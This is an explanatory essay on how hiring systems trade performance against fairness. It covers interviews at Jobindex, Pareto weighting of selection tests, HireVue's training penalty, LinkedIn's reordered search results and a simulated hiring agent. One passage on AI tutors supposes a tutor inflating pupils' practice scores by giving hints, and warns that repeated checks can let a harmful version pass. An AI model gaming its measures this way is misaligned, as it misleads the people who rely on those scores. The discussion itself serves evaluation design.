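For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about fairness at Jobindex, the Danish job portal: 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies that hire through the portal.

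Most of the 40 interviewees first defined fairness in terms of individuals, saying that qualifications should count and that age, gender or origin should not. When the interviewers asked how they would check a list of 20 qualified candidates for fairness, many began to think about groups. One recruiter said it would be a problem if half the suitable people were women but the list contained 18 women. A job seeker pointed out that a nursing shortlist with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas.

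Kaya and Bogers turn this into a rule that qualified people from every group should have the same chance of selection. They add that the qualifications may reflect past discrimination. Other wishes would be hard to put into a selection formula. Three job seekers wanted companies to give them feedback, and a sales manager wanted small firms to reach the same candidates as famous ones.

The choice of groups matters too. In the survey that Kaya and Bogers used to recruit job seekers, 74 of 246 people said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work, and they most often suspected their age was the reason. A formula that covered only gender would leave out the reason they suspected most. The interviews give a good idea of the range of views but not of how common each one is, since seven of the nine job seekers were men and everyone interviewed had a connection with one portal.

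Employers may have a narrower idea of fairness. *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (King's Business School, 2026) describes Elisabeth Kelan's interviews with 41 technology experts, human resources professionals, AI companies and advisers. The interviewees acknowledged that hiring software could discriminate, but rarely saw this as a reason to reject it. They usually went on to discuss legal exposure, damage to the brand, audits or human review, and presented audits and human review as ways to keep using the software.

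A firm that treats fairness as a legal risk will probably aim for whatever ratio keeps it out of court. It has little reason to go further, and may do less if the law weakens. Kelan studied how people talk about hiring software, so her interviews don't show how fairly their systems worked. She advises firms to decide how to test outcomes across groups, and who can overrule the software, before adopting it.

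### Five ways to combine two goals

Suppose an employer can choose between three hiring policies and has scored each from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 |

There are five common ways to make the choice.

| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w × speed + (1 − w) × fairness | X or Y |
| Floor | Maximise speed, with fairness at least 0.5 | Z |
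| Worst-served goal | Maximise the lower of the two scores | Z |
| Strict priority | Maximise fairness, and use speed only to break ties | Y |
| Pareto frontier | Show every policy that no other policy beats | X, Y and Z, for a person to choose from |

In a weighted sum, w is the share of the weight given to speed. X scores 0.2 + 0.8w, Y scores 1 − 0.8w, and Z scores 0.55 whatever the value of w. X scores at least 0.6 when w is 0.5 or more, and Y scores more than 0.6 when w is lower, so Z never wins, although it is the only policy that does tolerably well on both goals. A small change in w can also have a large effect, since moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches an employer from the slow, fair policy to the fast, unfair one.

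This happens because, on a graph, the straight line from X to Y passes through the point (0.6, 0.6), and Z lies just inside it. An employer could reach that point on average by tossing a coin for each vacancy to choose between X and Y. The average may be all that matters for speed, but half the vacancies would use the unfair policy, and a fair process for somebody else's job doesn't help the people who applied for those. Weighted sums work best when people would trade one goal for another at a steady rate, as with two kinds of cost.

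A floor is a minimum level of one goal that a policy must reach before the employer maximises another. With a fairness floor of 0.5, Y and Z qualify, and the employer picks Z because it is faster. A floor is easy to explain and prevents one goal from being sacrificed for another, but the result depends heavily on where the floor is set. At 0.6, only Y qualifies, so speed drops from 0.55 to 0.2. At 0.2, the employer picks X. The employer also gets no credit for fairness above the floor, and has no policy to choose if none reaches it.

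Maximising the score of the worst-served goal requires no weights or floor, but the scores must be comparable. Somebody must therefore decide that 0.55 for speed is as good as 0.55 for fairness. The rule can also give up a large gain on one goal for a small gain on another. An employer following it would prefer a policy scoring 0.56 on both goals to one scoring 0.55 for speed and 1.0 for fairness.

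Strict priority suits conditions that nothing should outweigh, such as a rule that a tutor must never tell a medical student something dangerous. It is too rigid for most scores that vary by degree. If fairness comes first, a gain of 0.01 in fairness outweighs any loss of speed, and because options rarely tie exactly on fairness, speed hardly ever affects the choice.

The Pareto frontier is the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. X, Y and Z are all on it. A fourth policy scoring 0.5 on both fairness and speed would not be, because Z scores higher on both. The frontier shows that moving from X to Z raises fairness by 0.35 and lowers speed by 0.45, but someone must still decide whether that trade is worth making.

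*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) lists weighted sums and floors among the standard ways to search for the frontier. A developer who tried every possible weight on these three policies would find X and Y but miss Z, while one who tried different floors would find all three. The paper's own method uses data to choose the weights, but someone must first supply a formula for how good each result is.

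### Pareto weighting of selection tests

Personnel psychologists faced this problem long before employers used machine learning. Cognitive ability tests help predict job performance, but in the American studies they relied on, Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below White applicants. Relying heavily on these tests therefore reduces the number of Black people hired.

De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, worked out the frontier for an employer with four sources of information: a cognitive test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness questionnaire and a questionnaire about past experience. They took each source's predictive value and the gap between groups on it from earlier research. They assumed that a quarter of applicants were Black and the rest were White,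 and that the employer hired 15 per cent of all applicants.

They first found the weights that gave the best expected job performance, then those that gave the highest impact ratio. They then calculated evenly spaced points between these extremes, each with the best performance possible at its ratio. The table shows four of the results. The last column applies each result's ratio to 1,000 applicants, of whom the employer hires 150.

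| Weight on cognitive test | Weight on conscientiousness | Expected performance of those hired (sd) | Impact ratio | Black applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 21 |
| 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 27 |
| 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 32 |

Accepting 5 per cent less expected performance raises the number of Black people hired by 51 per cent. Satisfying the four-fifths rule requires a much larger reduction, about 40 per cent, because the employer must rely on a questionnaire that predicts performance less well.

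Poorly chosen weights can give poor results on both goals. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the worst mix of the four sources gives an expected performance of 0.52, while another mix gives 0.74. An employer using the worst mix could expect much better performance by changing the weights, without hiring fewer Black applicants.

This frontier bulges outwards, so every point on it is the best choice for some weighting of the two goals, which was not true of Z. De Corte and colleagues still advise looking at the whole frontier before choosing a weight. Choosing the last row implies giving the impact ratio 62 per cent of the weight, and few managers could name that figure in advance. They could much more easily say whether 18 more Black hires are worth that loss of performance.

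The figures are calculated, and no employer in the study hired anyone with these weights. To see how much the results depended on the inputs, the researchers changed each one at random by up to half its value. The recommended weights still beat the inferior mixes in 87 to 98 per cent of comparisons when the researchers judged both goals together, giving each goal the importance implied by each point. The method handled only one measure of performance and did not cover hiring in several stages, which is how most large employers work. *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems for Multiple Minority Subgroups and Multiple Criteria* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2024) later extended the approach to several minority groups and several measures.

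### Machine learning versions

A program that scores video interviews may use thousands of features instead of four tests, so nobody can adjust the weights by hand. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, all of them at the vendor HireVue, proposed two ways to reduce group differences automatically. One of them, multipenalty optimisation, adds a penalty while the model is learning. In simplified form, the model minimises

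prediction error + λ × difference between groups' scores,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the difference. A further penalty keeps the model from relying too much on any feature. This is a weighted sum, with λ as the weight.

HireVue reports that both methods reduced group differences and that the multipenalty method preserved predictive accuracy better. The models learned to reproduce human evaluators' judgements, so that accuracy mainly measures agreement with evaluators and does not show that the people selected did better work.

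Other researchers had less success with a different approach. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) added weight to successful minority applicants in the training data. This narrowed the gap in selection rates a little but made the model less accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues object to such adjustments in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*. They show mathematically that adjusting a model to shrink group differences must create predictive bias, meaning that the same score implies different performance in different groups. Suppose a model correctly predicts average performance ratings of 3.6 for group A and 3.4 for group B. If a developer forces both averages to 3.5, the model under-predicts A by 0.1 and over-predicts B by 0.1. The American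 Psychological Association's principles, described earlier, treat such errors as a sign of unfairness.

How strong this objection is depends on whether the ratings are accurate. If biased managers caused the whole gap between 3.6 and 3.4, the adjusted predictions could be more accurate than the original ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) argues, about its own data, that a fairer model should depart somewhat from biased labels, so a slightly higher error can be acceptable. To find out whether its ratings are biased, an employer needs separate evidence about performance, such as sales figures or a blind review of people's work.

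The same paper combines several of the five methods. The researchers tried different weights on the gap between men's and women's score distributions and kept only the models on the Pareto frontier of error and gap. They then rejected any model whose error exceeded a set tolerance, which works like a floor for accuracy.

### LinkedIn's search results

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn, the professional networking site, used a floor in live searches to change the order in which recruiters saw candidates. The system first finds everyone who matches a recruiter's search and calculates the share of women and men among them. A model then scores candidates by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Finally, the system reorders the list so that each gender appears in roughly its share of the matching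 candidates, both from the top down and across the whole list.

Suppose 40 per cent of the matching candidates are women. At each place in the list, the number of women so far must be at least 0.4 times the place number, rounded down. The first three places must therefore include at least one woman, and the first five at least two. If a group is about to fall short, the program picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

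| Place | By score alone | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.92 | Woman, 0.91 |
| 4 | Woman, 0.91 | Man, 0.92 |
| 5 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.86 |

In this invented list, a woman with a score of 0.86 swaps places with a man who has 0.90. The loss in score is small because the two scores are close. It would be larger if few women had scores near the top.

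In 2018 LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, randomly giving half of them the reordered lists. The share of searches that met the minimum at every place rose from 33 to 95 per cent. The less well represented gender typically had about 77 per cent of its proportional share of the top 100 places before the change and about 99 per cent afterwards. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively changed by no more than about 1 per cent, which could easily be chance. LinkedIn then gave the new lists to all its recruiters.

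This is much stronger evidence than a calculation, because real recruiters used the lists. It shows that LinkedIn could make its lists far more representative without losing business. But a recruiter who preferred men could still scroll past the women. The message totals don't show whether recruiters contacted more women, and the company did not report hires.

The method also defines qualified candidates as those who match the recruiter's search. If a search excludes people with career breaks, and so removes more women than men, the program will reproduce the reduced share of women. Geyik and colleagues say that their mathematics works with any desired shares and that choosing them requires ethical, social and legal guidance.

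The version that LinkedIn used always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but can miss some with four or more. An employer that wanted fair shares by gender and three age bands at once would have six groups. The researchers designed another version that always meets the minimums, but the candidates it places near the top have somewhat lower scores.

### A simulated hiring agent

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, tested whether a program could learn a range of trade-offs between performance and fairness at once. Their program builds a team of 100 employees by accepting or rejecting simulated applicants, whose characteristics follow Belgian population statistics. Each applicant has a suitability score, and the program earns a reward for good hiring decisions. It also receives separate scores for fairness. The user can then ask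 for different combinations of performance and fairness and compare the resulting policies.

A program trained on performance alone was already close to perfect on all five measures of equal treatment between women and men. Adding a group fairness measure to its goals lowered performance only slightly. These results may be due more to the simulation than to the method. If suitable women and men are equally easy to recognise, accurate hiring is nearly enough to treat the groups equally.

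Treating similar individuals alike was harder, and programs that did well on performance did worse at it. The researchers measured it in two ways. One compares the chances of being hired across all pairs of applicants, and the other compares each decision with those for the most similar applicants. Programs that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, so a developer who used only one could wrongly believe the problem was solved.

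The researchers also biased the program's reward with a bonus of 0.1 for men. When fairness was among the program's goals, the bonus hardly changed how it treated women and men. That is encouraging for employers whose performance ratings are slightly biased. However, in the simulation, the program can receive feedback on whether each decision was correct, even for applicants it rejected. Real employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they could not calculate several of these measures.

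### Combining goals in a tutor

The rewards for AI tutors described earlier fit the same five methods. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a weighted sum of the simulated pupil's success and a penalty for bad teaching, and their results can be read as a trade-off frontier. Compared with no penalty, a moderate penalty lowered success by 10.9 points and the share of solutions given away by 78.9 points. A heavy penalty lowered success by another 4.1 points and the share given away by only another 5.2.

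Which of these tutors is best depends on how much success we would give up to have fewer answers given away. If avoiding one percentage point of answers given away is worth less than 0.14 points of success, the tutor with no penalty is best. If it is worth more than 0.79 points, the tutor with the heavy penalty is best. Between those values, the one with the moderate penalty is best. A school that buys a tutor accepts some value for this trade-off, usually without knowing it.

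Other developers have set conditions that good performance on other goals cannot offset. For the medical tutor ClinTutor-R1, a pleasant manner cannot make up for a safety failure, and the tutor that Macina and colleagues trained lost its whole reward if it made a false statement. These conditions suit faults that a judge can recognise in a single conversation.

Independence is fairly easy to include in the objective, because a developer can test the pupil on a new problem without the tutor. Motivation is harder to include. None of the tutoring rewards described earlier included a real pupil's motivation, and a simulated pupil doesn't get bored or decide to give up mathematics. A reward for encouraging words is a poor substitute, because a tutor can say them whether or not the pupil wants to continue.

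Floors look more promising than weights. A company could maximise results on a test taken without AI, but release only tutors whose pupils like learning about as much as a comparison group does. The floor is hard to set because surveys of pupils are imprecise. If the margin of error is 0.1 standard deviations either way, a company that rejects every tutor with a measured fall will reject about half of the harmless ones. If it rejects only tutors with a measured fall of more than 0.1, it will keep nearly all the harmless ones, but also half of those that really cause a fall of 0.1. Reducing both errors requires a larger survey.

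### Goals that resist scoring

When a goal has no good measure, an employer or school can keep human judgement as a separate criterion. For example, a recruiter might write down her view of an applicant before seeing the computer's score, and the firm might require both to be favourable. Averaging the two would let a high score outweigh a serious concern, and a recruiter who sees the score first may simply agree with it. Human judgement also brings its own errors. In the Pakistani trial, managers' ratings of teachers protected pupils' love of learning but favoured men.

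A second approach is to measure a goal but use the measure only as a check, never as a reward in training. If a curiosity questionnaire has a flaw, the tutor has then had no chance to learn to exploit it. In a simulation, Cimpean and colleagues trained programs on some fairness measures and calculated the others afterwards. The remaining group measures stayed high, but the individual fairness measure they had left out was often low. They would have missed this if they had looked only at the measures used in training.

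Withholding a measure from training is not enough if the company then uses it to choose between many versions. Suppose a check wrongly passes a harmful AI tutor 5 per cent of the time. If a company tests 20 harmful versions, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. By releasing a version that passed, the company would optimise against the check without meaning to. The recruitment study on gender bias in embeddings avoided this by testing its chosen model on the held-back data only once. A company that needs repeated checks should use new questions and new pupils each time, and ideally let an outside body hold the results.

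The third approach is to revise the target on a fixed schedule. This is a practical version of the theorem on updating a proxy, which assumed that somebody could see the goals left out. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose a formula for it. The system minimises

cost to the organisation + γ × harm to others − δ × benefit to others,

and the organisation adjusts γ, the weight on harm, as affected people report what is happening to them. Their example is a company that gives employees time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but so do the informal conversations that helped people work together. The company could then add the lost conversations to its costs.

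Nokhiz and colleagues argue for this idea without testing it. A school would have to set the review date and name the people who decide before it knows the results. Otherwise it may change the target because the numbers are embarrassing, but not because pupils are unhappy. It should also keep at least one measure unchanged, because if the whole target changes every year, no one can tell whether anything has improved.

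### Hidden values and extra measures

Critics of combined objectives say that weights make a moral choice look like a technical setting. For example, *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) selects a model for law school admissions by giving accuracy a weight of 0.5 and two measures of fairness weights of 0.2 and 0.3. Nothing in the data can show that these weights are right, and an applicant who lost a place because of them would find them hard to contest.

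The criticism of weighted objectives is fair, but a single target has the same problem in a worse form. An employer who tracks only time to hire has given it a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of 0. When several weights are written down, people can at least dispute them. The Pareto frontier makes that easier because it shows how much of one goal each choice would give up for another.

Employers who build their own models rarely see how performance and fairness trade off. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight widely used tools that let people without technical training build predictive models. Most of the tools did not show this trade-off clearly, and many encouraged users to trust the results too much. A human resources manager using such a tool would probably accept whichever model it recommended, usually the most accurate one.

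Another objection is that several measures can be gamed as easily as one. Extra measures help only if they fail in different ways. If a tutor inflates practice scores by giving hints, an exam without hints will still reveal it. But a second questionnaire adds little if pupils tick the cheerful answer on both. The essay scoring described earlier had this weakness, because the human raters and the programs both gave higher marks to longer essays.

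Adding measures also makes it harder to choose a policy. Suppose ten policies' scores on each goal are unrelated to their scores on the others. On average, about three of the ten will be on the Pareto frontier with two goals, about five with three goals, and about eight with five goals. With five goals, the frontier therefore rules out only about two policies, and a manager can defend nearly any policy by pointing to the goal it serves best. Cimpean and colleagues' program produced so many policies that they coloured only a representative selection in their charts and showed the rest in grey. A few measures, each protecting something the others miss, are therefore more useful than a long list.

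### Limits in American law

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 restricts how an employer may pursue fairness between groups. An employer may not change applicants' test results, or hold them to different pass marks, because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For example, an employer cannot add five points to every Black applicant's score or set a lower pass mark for women.

De Corte and colleagues argued in 2007 that their method complies with the law because every applicant faces the same weights and the same pass mark. Group membership affects only the choice of weights. They also saw it as a way to find the less unequal alternatives that are relevant under disparate-impact law. Such an alternative should be about as valid as the original test, and whether 5 per cent less performance is close enough is a value judgement.

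With a penalty such as HireVue's, a developer can use group data while training the model and then apply a single formula to everyone. LinkedIn's method goes further, because a candidate's gender directly affects her place in the list. A search ranking may not count as an employment test under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but an employer who used the same procedure to decide whom to reject would take a much greater legal risk.

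An employer is also legally safer if it studies the frontier and fixes the weights before anyone applies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of firefighter promotion exams because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court required strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. It also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

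Even that might be challenged, since the employer would have chosen the weights partly for their effect on racial groups. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* reviews the legal history of these methods and advises employers on using Pareto weighting. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal selection guidelines has made the legal position less certain. Many improvements carry little of this risk because they do not depend on anyone's group. An employer can drop a requirement that does not predict performance, shorten an interview that busy people abandon, or tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.
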